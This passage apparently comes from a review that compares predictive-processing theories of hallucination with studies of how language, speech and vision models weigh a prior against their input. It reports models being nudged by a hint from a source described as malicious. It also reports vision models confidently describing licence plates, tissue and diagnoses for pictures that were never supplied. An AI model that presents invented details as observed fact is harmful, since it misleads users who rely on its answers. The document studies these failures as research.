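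Bayes' theorem requires a hint's effect on the odds of an answer to be 361 times as large when the source is right 95% of the time as when it is right 5% of the time. The effect was about 4.3 times as large in a small Qwen model and 1.5 times as large in a small Gemma model. Both models still moved towards the hinted answer when the source was right 25% of the time, which is chance, and even when it was never right. They could move away from an answer, since a hint that "the answer is not (X)" made X less likely, but they made little use of the source's stated accuracy. A hint from "my dog" had about as much effect as one from "my friend", and a hint from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still slightly raised the odds of the hinted answer.

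But the same models handled their own certainty well. For a fixed source, a Bayesian should multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability. On average, the models did roughly this for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. These results all come from models with two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may use the stated accuracy better.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes a similar comparison with a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B. The model received a statement from a reliable or an unreliable source about how often an outcome occurs, followed by actual outcomes. A Bayesian would discount the unreliable statement from the start and abandon it once the outcomes contradicted it. After sixteen outcomes, the model kept 0.30 of the unreliable statement and 0.77 of the reliable one. But it had not discounted the unreliable statement at the start,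 and it moved towards the new evidence at the same rate in both cases.

A model could fail here because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to an earlier benchmark called Learn2Discern. The distinction matters for the comparison with brains because predictive processing attributes hallucination to a false estimate of precision, which is a different fault from a correct estimate that has no effect on the answer.

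Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models in a separate check whether a proposed solution to a logic problem met all the conditions. Models that had correctly rejected a solution still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it was supplied as outside evidence.

Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight the prior keeps. Their study covers twelve models and more than ten million trials, and its main task is arithmetic. In their example, the model must compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator reports 137. They describe the result with a simple rule:

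log-odds after the evidence = w × log-odds before + push from the evidence

A Bayesian would weight its prior at exactly w = 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. At w = 0.4, a model that starts at 0.9 for A acts as if it had started at about 0.71. The 80% document then raises its probability for B to 0.62 instead of the correct 0.31, so the model wrongly switches to B.

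Here the prior had too little weight against the input, rather than too much. In the study by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, models gave the prior about the right weight. The two studies differ in task, model and type of evidence, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear. Kawada and Kellis also found that the weights depended on the pairing of model and subject, and that the prior kept more weight when a user supplied a value than when a tool supplied the same value.

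A single control for how much to trust the input therefore looks unlikely, and studies of attention heads also suggest this. Heads are the attention operations that each layer of a transformer runs in parallel. Researchers had identified some heads that favoured the context and others that favoured memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later work in which heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and in which the effect of altering several heads together was not the sum of their separate effects. If the network represents precision, it probably does not do so in any single head.

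### Tests borrowed from perception research

Psychologists commonly measure how people weight their senses by presenting two cues that disagree slightly, such as how wide an object looks and how wide it feels, and working out the weight of each from the person's answer. People often come close to the ideal observer, who weights each cue by its precision.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method to six vision-language models, which had to locate a marker from an image and a written cue. The researchers estimated each cue's reliability from the model's errors when it had only that cue, and used these estimates to calculate the ideal weights. They then measured the slope of changes in the actual weights against changes in the ideal ones, where 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.99, Phi-4-multimodal reached 0.23, and the other three fell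 in between.

So some models weight cues close to the theoretical optimum, at least on this task, but an accurate model can still weight them badly. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models similar tasks, including estimating the straight-line distance between the two ends of a maze path. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with only a written description and much worse with only a picture. Given both, it should have almost ignored the picture, but it gave the picture too much weight.

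Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, come closest to the document example. In one of their cases, a passage describes an overcast grey sky and the accompanying photograph shows a blue one. They blurred the photographs and replaced words in the passages at random, in 36 combinations. They then tried to predict each model's preference from three simpler measurements, its preference with the passage alone, with the picture alone and with neither:

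log-odds with both = prior log-odds + b₁ × evidence from text + b₂ × evidence from image

An ideal observer who treats the two sources as independent has b₁ = b₂ = 1. With fitted weights, the rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in a fourth, on combinations of blur and noise not used to fit it. With both weights fixed at 1, it did much worse, explaining 48% instead of 80% for Qwen3.5-4B. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive also did worse. The fitted weights barely changed when the researchers hid parts of the pictures or made the passages less relevant instead of using blur and noise.

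This is good evidence that the third premise describes the models' behaviour, since they blend a prior with their inputs in a regular way. It is weaker evidence that they estimate precision, because replacing much of a passage with random words may also remove the words that support the answer. The text then contains less evidence, and any reader would rely on it less. When Guo and colleagues left the hint intact and changed only its stated reliability, the models weighted it poorly.

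### Counting the document twice

Context-aware decoding is a method for models that pay too little attention to their documents. The program runs the model twice for each token, once with the document in the context and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

new probability ∝ (probability with document)^(1 + α) / (probability without document)^α

At α = 0 nothing changes, and larger values push the output further from what the model would have produced from memory. Engineers describe this as reducing the influence of the prior, and relative to the document it does. But suppose the model already follows Bayes' theorem, so that the probability with the document is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Most of the prior then cancels:

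new probability ∝ prior × likelihood^(1 + α)

The prior keeps its normal weight and the document counts 1 + α times. With α = 1, a document that is 80% reliable multiplies the odds by 16, although its reliability justifies only a factor of four, and the probability of B rises to 0.64 instead of 0.31. Circular inference, the account of psychosis in which the brain counts the same evidence repeatedly, involves the same arithmetic. The method should therefore help a model that underweights documents and harm one that doesn't.

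Pham Van and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the supplied facts, which can be right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. Each correct answer scores +1, each wrong answer −1 and each abstention 0. A system's final score is the average multiplied by 100. The methods they tested included AdaCAD, a version of context-aware decoding that increases α when the model's probabilities with and without the context differ more.

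With correct facts, AdaCAD raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.7 to 66.8, the highest of any method. In 267 cases, the model knew the answer but received wrong facts. Without special decoding, it answered wrongly in 20% of these cases and mostly abstained. Ordinary context-aware decoding raised the share of wrong answers to 48%, and AdaCAD raised it to 70%.

AdaCAD fails because the source that is wrong can't be identified from the disagreement between a document and memory alone. When the supplied facts were wrong, its average α was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). Pham Van and Tran prove that this limit applies to any measure of disagreement whose value stays the same when the document and the memory are swapped. Deciding between them requires separate evidence about each, plus an estimate of how often documents are right.

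In the paper's own system, the model first writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, and a small trained network rates how likely each note is to be true. The user states how often the context is right, and the system shifts the odds accordingly. When the model knew the answer but the context was wrong, writing notes raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 67% for a Qwen3.5 model and from 12% to 32% for Llama.

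This system is closer to precision weighting than anything found inside the models so far, and engineers had to add it from outside. But on ClashEval, where 89% of the passages were false, a method that ignored the passage and often abstained did better with Llama. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model mostly lacked the knowledge, the system scored 2.0 and the plain model 11.4. Better weighting can't help a model that has no relevant knowledge to weigh, as with the models asked about Adam Kalai's dissertation.

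### Common associations against stated facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which attributes hallucinations to how often patterns appear in training text, looks for cases where the prior does override the supplied information. In its first test, the model reads a description of a scientist that fits two similar people, then a fact that rules one out, and has to choose between the two names. On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

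The researchers also asked about the decisive facts in two separate checks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting, 61% of the errors came on questions where it had passed both checks, so in those cases it had the knowledge but did not apply it when choosing.

When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, the models made almost no errors. Six of the eight combinations of model and setting made none, a seventh made five, and the eighth got 3.4% wrong. This is evidence against a prior strong enough to override a clear document, and for the simpler half of the fourth premise, that models go wrong when the relevant text is missing.

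A second test puts the decisive information in the question itself. For example, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Walking is wrong because the mechanic needs the tractor. On 500 such problems, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors fit the idea of an underweighted input much better, because the models had all the information they needed and still chose the action that usually goes with such situations.

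It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause. The researchers could not measure how often the associations occur in the models' training text. They did test whether models prefer famous scientists, using the traffic, length and links of Wikipedia pages to measure fame, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They suggest that the misleading association links a person to a particular award, job or field, which is plausible but harder to test. The models could also have made the tractor errors because they failed to work out what the question required, with no prior involved.

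### What predictive coding adds to Bhatt's detector

Bhatt turns the fourth premise into a tool for catching hallucinations. His central signal, uptake, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

uptake = Σ P(answer | Q, D) × log [P(answer | Q, D) / P(answer | Q)]

Q is the question, D is the document, and the sum runs over possible answers. In practice he approximates uptake by the change in the log-probability of the answer's tokens when the document is present. High uptake is supposed to mean that the document informed the answer.

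Uptake is an unreliable measure of faithfulness to a document, even for a perfect Bayesian reader. It is 1.83 when a 99% reliable document overturns the reader's belief in A, but only 0.10 when an equally reliable document confirms A, because the reader had little left to learn. Both answers are faithful to the document, but the second looks much like the answer of a model that never used it. A model that accepts a false document also gets a high score, so treating high uptake as evidence of truth would have supported the glue answer to the pizza question.

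Bhatt combines uptake with three other signals. "Stress" measures how much the detector's rewording of a claim changes the judgement of whether the document supports it. "Conflict" measures whether the reworded claims contradict the answer. "Rationalization" measures how much the model's repeated explanations of a claim overlap. Without training, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of questions, documents and answers. This means it ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a faithful one about 80% of the time. A trained classifier with three additional features reached 0.87. But Bhatt also gives the number of training examples as 200 and mentions no held-out set, so the higher figure may be too high an estimate.

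A consistent explanation is poor evidence that a claim is true. Models rationalized false claims as consistently as true ones, which Bhatt attributes to explanations that start from the claim and defend it. Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent similarly produced a coherent account of a maze it had never entered.

Predictive coding seems to have contributed little, if anything, here. Context-aware decoding uses the same two quantities as uptake without appealing to the brain. Stress comes from the information bottleneck, a separate idea that a good representation keeps only what is relevant. Bhatt doesn't report how well uptake performs alone, or how it compares with the plain probability of the answer given the document. Without those figures, it is unclear whether uptake is useful, and even less clear whether the theory behind it is.

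Bhatt's best reply is that theory guided how he combined the signals, since a simple average achieved only 0.48, no better than chance. But the average may have failed just because high uptake is meant to indicate a faithful answer, while high stress and conflict are meant to indicate a hallucination. Anyone could fix that by reversing a sign.

A detector really based on predictive processing would need an estimate of precision to flag answers that moved too little or too much in response to the document. Bhatt's detector has no such estimate, so it can't distinguish a geology textbook from a satirical article about eating rocks.

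## Vision and speech models with weak, missing or contradicted input

Speech recognisers and vision-language models receive a signal from the world, unlike a language model asked about a dissertation. Researchers can weaken that signal, remove it or make it contradict what the model expects, so these models should offer the best chance of finding support for the fourth premise.

### Words written over silence

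Whisper, the speech recogniser that de Boer and colleagues took as their best case, has two parts. An encoder converts 30-second windows of sound into lists of numbers. A decoder, which is in effect a language model with a recording in its context, writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the words already written.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of English interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. The researchers looked for recordings where two runs gave different text and at least one contained extra words, then checked these by hand. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed anything Whisper invented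 identically twice. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in one run and a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash in the other. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% included violence, false personal details, or the language of broadcasters and websites.

If weak input causes the inventions, they should be more common where there is less speech. They were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia than for the control group (1.7% against 1.2%), and the aphasia recordings were also more voiceless on average (41% against 15%). But within each group, recordings with and without inventions were almost equally voiceless. Among speakers with aphasia, the figures were 42.4% with inventions and 40.6% without. Recordings with more words also had more inventions. Pauses therefore seem to play only a small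 part.

Removing speech altogether has a much larger effect. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on clips whose correct transcript is empty. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures rise to 100%. Published rates vary widely, partly because of choices like this and differences in test recordings. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.97% on 8,732 clips of city noise, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3% for the same version.

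The recogniser wrote words for room tone less often than for music or traffic, which fits the idea that silence reaching a working ear is evidence that nobody is speaking. Benrimoh and colleagues built this idea into their simulated listener. Music and traffic are more ambiguous, and some of the music may have contained singing. Still, the recogniser wrote words for more than half of the silent clips, which it would not have done if it had weighed silence properly.

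Whisper's transcripts also suggest a prior. In the city noise, 55.2% of them were the single word "so". Other common outputs are "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued", which look like subtitles. Zolkepli compiled a list of 40,891 such phrases from public sources, and 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on real recordings without voices exactly matched an entry. We can therefore say what the prior predicted, which is not the case in many appeals to priors.

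### Hearing "White Christmas"

People also report sounds in noise when they expect them. In *Another White Christmas*, Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001) asked 44 students to listen to white noise and press a button when they believed they heard Bing Crosby singing "White Christmas". The researchers never played the song during the noise, but 14 students (32%) pressed at least once. In *Psychosis proneness, loneliness, and hallucinations in nonclinical individuals*, Lincoln, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used Judy Garland's "Somewhere Over the Rainbow" because their students did not know "White Christmas" well. In three minutes of noise, 45 of 76 students (59.2%) reported hearing the song.

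That is close to Whisper's rate on room tone, but the two percentages measure different things. The students pressed the button an average of 2.6 times each, so they reported nothing for most of the three minutes, while Whisper produced words on most of the clips. The students had also just heard the song and been given a strong hint that it might be playing, whereas Whisper's priors came from training.

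It is also unclear how many students heard anything. The instructions said that the song might lie "below the auditory threshold" but asked students to press if they believed they heard it clearly. Lincoln and colleagues suggest that some may have pressed to do well at the task. They found no link between the number of presses and a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations. In the 2001 study, the students who pressed did score higher on such a questionnaire, but a tendency to fantasise predicted presses better. Merckelbach and van de Ven took this as a sign that some people simply endorse odd statements. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* points out that a tendency to fantasise could instead lead people to have the experiences they report.

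Two other studies help separate the effect of the listener's expectation from that of the sound. *I'm whispering a white Christmas* (2025) found more false reports when the noise was a babble of many voices than when it was random noise with the same spectrum. Babble contains scraps of speech that can match the expected words, so listeners were responding to the input as well as to the suggestion. *The effect of auditory verbal imagery on signal detection in hallucination-prone individuals* (Moseley, Smailes and colleagues, 2016) found that hallucination-prone people needed less evidence to report a signal while imagining speech.

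A listener can stop making false reports by saying "yes" less readily or by getting better at telling signal from noise. The same distinction matters for repairing Whisper.

### Teaching a recogniser to stay quiet

The obvious fix is to train Whisper on sounds without speech, with an empty transcript as the target. A team working on Malay included such clips when training one of its versions of Whisper. In Zolkepli's tests, that version wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips, down from 59.5% for the model it was built on. But the training had mostly made it less likely to write anything, since it also correctly transcribed just 41.1% of a set of spoken phrases, down from 68.0%.

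Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that "thank you for watching" was sometimes the correct transcription. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they received these recordings. The recordings reduced false words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved transcription of the phrases when the audio contained them in 32. The best model wrote words for one of 42 silent clips, and its score on audio containing the phrases rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. That score may overstate its accuracy on real speech, since the test phrases were synthetic too. The model still wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings in another set, although Zolkepli had chosen these because recognisers failed on them. It also became less accurate across a test of 58 languages.

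A speech recogniser could transcribe a voice from a silent recording even if it gave the sound exactly the right weight. Suppose it meets one silent clip in training for every 10,000 with speech. If the sound in a new recording favours silence by 100 to one, Bayes' theorem still gives odds of 100 to one that somebody is speaking. On this reading, the error comes from a prior that gives silence very little probability, rather than from giving the input too little weight.

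Evidence from inside the network also supports the premise. Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, which work on the text written so far, not directly on the sound. When Wang and colleagues switched off three of these heads in every layer, the share of city-noise clips with invented text fell from 99.97% to 24.10%. Retraining only those heads on non-speech audio reduced the share to 15.51%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clear English speech. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way eliminated the invented text but also destroyed the decoder's ability to transcribe.

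In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder's activity contains information that distinguishes cases where Whisper invents text from cases where it doesn't. By altering that activity, they cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%. So the network has usable evidence that the decoder normally does not use. It is less certain which part of the model is at fault. In Zolkepli's experiments, adjusting only the attention layers barely taught the model to stop inventing text, and the large gains came from also adjusting the small networks that follow them.

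A recogniser's design also affects how often it invents text. Wang and colleagues tested one that labels each short slice of sound separately and has a "blank" label for slices that add no text. Without any special training, it invented text for 13.52% of the city-noise clips.

Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, because five other companies' services invented nothing on 187 recordings. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show where the other services fail. Newer recognisers also invent text. According to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, compared with 4.5% for the study's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is. That estimate sounds a lot like precision weighting, but the study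 attributes most of the reduction to a general instruction that guides the decoder.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

A missing picture is a more extreme case than a silent recording, because the model receives no visual input at all. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without one. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model answered without mentioning the missing picture or expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence.

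Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and estimated the size of a crowd at ninety-eight people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with supporting details. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually know that their visions are unreal, but none of these answers included any hint that what they described was unreal.

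Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The prompt said that an image was attached, but none was. The diagnosis varied from run to run, which shows that the question did little to determine it, but each answer gave a definite one. The answers leaned heavily towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. Most moles are harmless, so this prior does not reflect patients in general. It is much closer to the mix of images that people publish and write about.

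Four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual scores on six standard tests when they were given no pictures. Part of that is luck, since most of the questions were multiple choice. GPT-5.1 scored 48% without pictures and 76% with them on MMMU-Pro, where each question has four options and random guessing would score 25%. The questions evidently contain many clues, some of which may have appeared in the models' training data.

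When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked for a best guess, its scores fell on all three tests where they tried this. The update rule doesn't explain the drop, because the visual input was equally absent whether or not the model was told. They infer that the model operates in two different ways, but they did not examine its internals. The extra wording may simply have made its answers more cautious.

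Other results also suggest that a model's behavior depends on more than whether its input is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld pictures from four open models. Three never refused to answer, while the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. It lacked the picture in both cases, so the kind of question must have made the difference.

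The fault persists in newer models than those in the original study. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. A separate program that checks whether the picture matches the question reduced the rate to 7.5%. *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, June 2026) reported that both systems produced strange pictures when users asked them to restore an image but attached none.

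### Five-legged animals and honest circles

Under the premise, models also fail when the input is present but has too little influence on the output. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals and asked how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of these right, and was right about 10% of the time on flags with altered stars or stripes. The researchers conclude that the models mostly answered from memory without inspecting the legs. But accuracy was lowest for birds, whose legs are thin, so trouble seeing the legs may have contributed.

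In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as circles that really do differ in size. Many models treated them as illusions. This is nearly the reverse of the human error, which is to see two equal circles as unequal because of the shapes around them. A model that calls two unequal circles equal is repeating what people usually write about such pictures rather than being affected by the illusion.

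The leg and circle examples therefore involve a prior, but it may be a prior about text rather than about how things look. Predictive processing places the expectation within perception, so a defender who applies it here would have to show that the expectation changes how the model represents the picture, not just the sentence it writes afterwards.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, ran the closest test of the fourth premise so far. They collected 2,320 pictures that contradict a likely statement, for example a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. For eleven open models they measured the strength of the prior without the picture, then blurred the picture or added noise, and fitted a rule:

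log-odds that the picture wins = a × log(clarity) − b × strength of the prior + constant

Clarity here measures precision and falls as blur or noise increases. Both a and b were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models, and the two effects were mostly additive. The theory predicts this pattern. Blurring a full-size picture had almost no effect in some models because their software first shrinks the picture, which removes most of the blur. Researchers who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that clarity has no effect on a model.

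The effects were also small. Clarity and the strength of the prior together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer the models gave. Even with a clean picture, the models gave the expected answer in 18% to 36% of the main set of conflicts, and the weighting rule is poor at predicting which ones. Weighting therefore has a real effect, but individual answers depend mostly on other factors.

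### Subtracting the expectation

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding, which tries to correct the balance between the image and the model's expectations without retraining. It uses the same formula as context-aware decoding, but compares the model's outputs for the clean image and for a copy distorted by noise. The noise makes the model depend more on its expectations.

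Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a spoon, and the model has written "a plate and a". With α = 1, the program scores each possible next word by squaring its probability given the clean picture and dividing the result by its probability given the distorted one. It then rescales the scores to add up to one.

| Next word | Clean picture | Distorted picture | Clean² ÷ distorted | New probability |
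|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| spoon | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| napkin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The correction changes the model's answer from "fork" to "spoon". The division can also raise the scores of absurd words. If "giraffe" had a probability of 0.001 with the clean picture and 0.00001 with the distorted one, it would score 0.10, the same as "napkin". The program therefore discards words that are far less likely than the most likely word with the clean picture.

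The method treats a word as suspect if the model gives it a high probability when shown the distorted picture. Suppose the photograph did show a fork, but partly hidden, and the model gave "fork" a probability of 0.6 with the clean picture and 0.8 with the distorted one, and gave the rest to "spoon". The correction would reduce "fork" to 0.36, and the model would wrongly answer "spoon". This is a real drawback because expected objects are usually present.

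Contrastive decoding raised all three models' accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions about objects that are often found together, half of them present in the picture and half absent. But only InstructBLIP claimed less often that an absent object was present. Its rate fell from 43% to 36%, while the rate rose from 29% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20% to 24% for Qwen-VL, as calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL gained accuracy by answering "yes" more often, which helped on the objects that were present. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues more generally that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucinations.

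### Poor sight, unused evidence or missing lessons

Subtracting the prior helps so unevenly that something other than an overweight prior may be at fault. The image encoder, for example, may never pick up the fifth leg. In Vankadaru and DuTell's study, blurring the object that contradicts the expectation, such as the eagle, made the models favour the expected answer more, while greying out an area of the same size elsewhere had almost no effect. But sharpening the object did not help the open models, and cropping the picture to the object usually made them worse. If these models had simply failed to detect the object, a closer view should have helped.

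The network may also encode the evidence but not use it. In earlier work that Vankadaru and DuTell review, researchers could still read the visual evidence from a model's internal activity when it gave the expected answer instead of the one the picture supported. Vankadaru and DuTell found that this evidence reaches the answer in the second half of the network, through a small group of attention heads. Disabling 20 of these heads reversed between 2% and 25% of the answers that had followed the picture. Strengthening them corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed expectation. Unused evidence therefore explains some of these errors, but giving it more weight leaves most of them uncorrected. The models use the same route when picture and expectation agree, so there is no sign of a separate mechanism that detects a mismatch.

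Neither explanation covers a picture that was never sent. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, blame the training instead. They prove that the best model that ignores pictures has a training error only slightly higher than the best model overall, if the question mostly gives the answer away:

extra error from ignoring the picture = information the picture adds once the question is known

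If "yes" is correct for 90% of a certain kind of question, ignoring the picture adds at most 0.47 bits per answer to the model's loss. Similarly, almost every dog in the training pictures has four legs, so a model could learn to answer "four" without counting and its loss would barely increase. Ordinary training also contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so it doesn't teach the model how to respond to them.

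Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question four times: with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. This training, combined with an earlier step that trained the connector to match questions with pictures, cut the rate of unsupported answers on such inputs from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models. The image encoder stayed unchanged. General training in refusing did not have this effect, so the models needed examples where the picture was the reason to decline.

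The account also led to the correct prediction that answers to black pictures would disappear after the repair, and that the remaining errors would involve wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The repair has a drawback, as it did for Whisper. Across four training runs, one model wrongly declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a valid picture.

Ahmed and colleagues derived this repair from the training objective, and they would not have learned from predictive processing, a theory of the brain, that ordinary refusal training would fail. A defender of the theory can still reply that the training taught the models when to trust their input, which is the role of precision. That may be a fair description of the result.

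Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all three relied on the picture less when it was degraded. When shown only the part of a picture containing the object that contradicted expectations, they gave the answer the object supported 83% to 91% of the time. When shown a random part of the same size, they gave that answer 30% to 51% of the time. Falling back on an expectation is reasonable when the decisive object is missing, but it is harder to excuse the 9% to 17% of cases where the object filled the picture and the model still gave another answer.

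## Calibration and precision are different things

Sharpening a picture or giving it more weight can correct a vision model's mistake only if the picture contains the answer. Some questions provide no evidence about the answer. For example, a user might ask a language model for the birthday of someone its training data never mentions. The question is clear and complete, but it contains no clue to the date, so the model should give each of the 365 days the same probability. If it must name a day, it will be wrong 364 times in 365 on average.

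That model is nonetheless perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace the idea to a 1982 paper by A. P. Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. In general, for every level of confidence c:

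P(answer is correct | confidence in it = c) = c

The model's confidence in whichever date it names is 1/365, and one such answer in 365 is right, so the two sides agree.

### Weight, probability and wording

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the weight a system gives its input relative to its prior, the probability it assigns to an answer, and the confidence its wording conveys.

Precision determines how much weight a signal gets. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* measures errors in estimated precision by the ratio of estimated to true precision, where 1 is correct. The woman listening for the neighbour's dog has a true sensory precision of 4 and a prior precision of 1. Her average squared error is 0.2 if she estimates both correctly, and 0.65 if she judges her hearing to be a sixteenth as precise as it is. Because the average error never falls to zero, her estimate can be wrong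 even when her weighting is exactly right. The paper calls a wrong ratio "precision miscalibration", which makes calibration and precision easier to confuse.

Calibration concerns the probability assigned to an answer, and a forecaster can be calibrated while weighting her evidence very badly. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. Her forecasts match how often it rains over the year, although she gives no weight to the clouds overhead.

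The wording of answers can differ from both their calibration and their precision. "The birthday is 3 July" sounds certain, whatever probability the model assigns to that date. Stating the probability is honest but awkward, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots, asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, all gave wrong answers without searching the web. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT noted that the letters can mean different things, then invented a meaning. Readers can't tell from either phrasing how probable the model's answer was.

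### Why a good predictor of text makes things up

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated text predictor must produce some falsehoods even if every statement in its training data is true. They call a predictor calibrated if its probability of producing a statement matches how often statements like it occur in real text. Their result concerns facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

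Suppose a fifth of the statements in the training data are facts that appear there only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated predictor therefore gives about a fifth of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

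With n training documents, the simplest form of their result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when there are many false statements and the training set is large. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

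The result doesn't cover everything that models invent. Kalai and Vempala expect the title of a book or article to appear many times, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so they see no statistical need for a model to make titles up. The bound therefore fits the birthday better than the false dissertation titles, which may have another cause, such as a network that stores rare titles unreliably even when its training data contained them.

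### From writing to classifying

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general result by turning the text predictor into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

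error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

For the stranger, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its error rate is 0.5 because it wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate when writing of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is only slightly higher.

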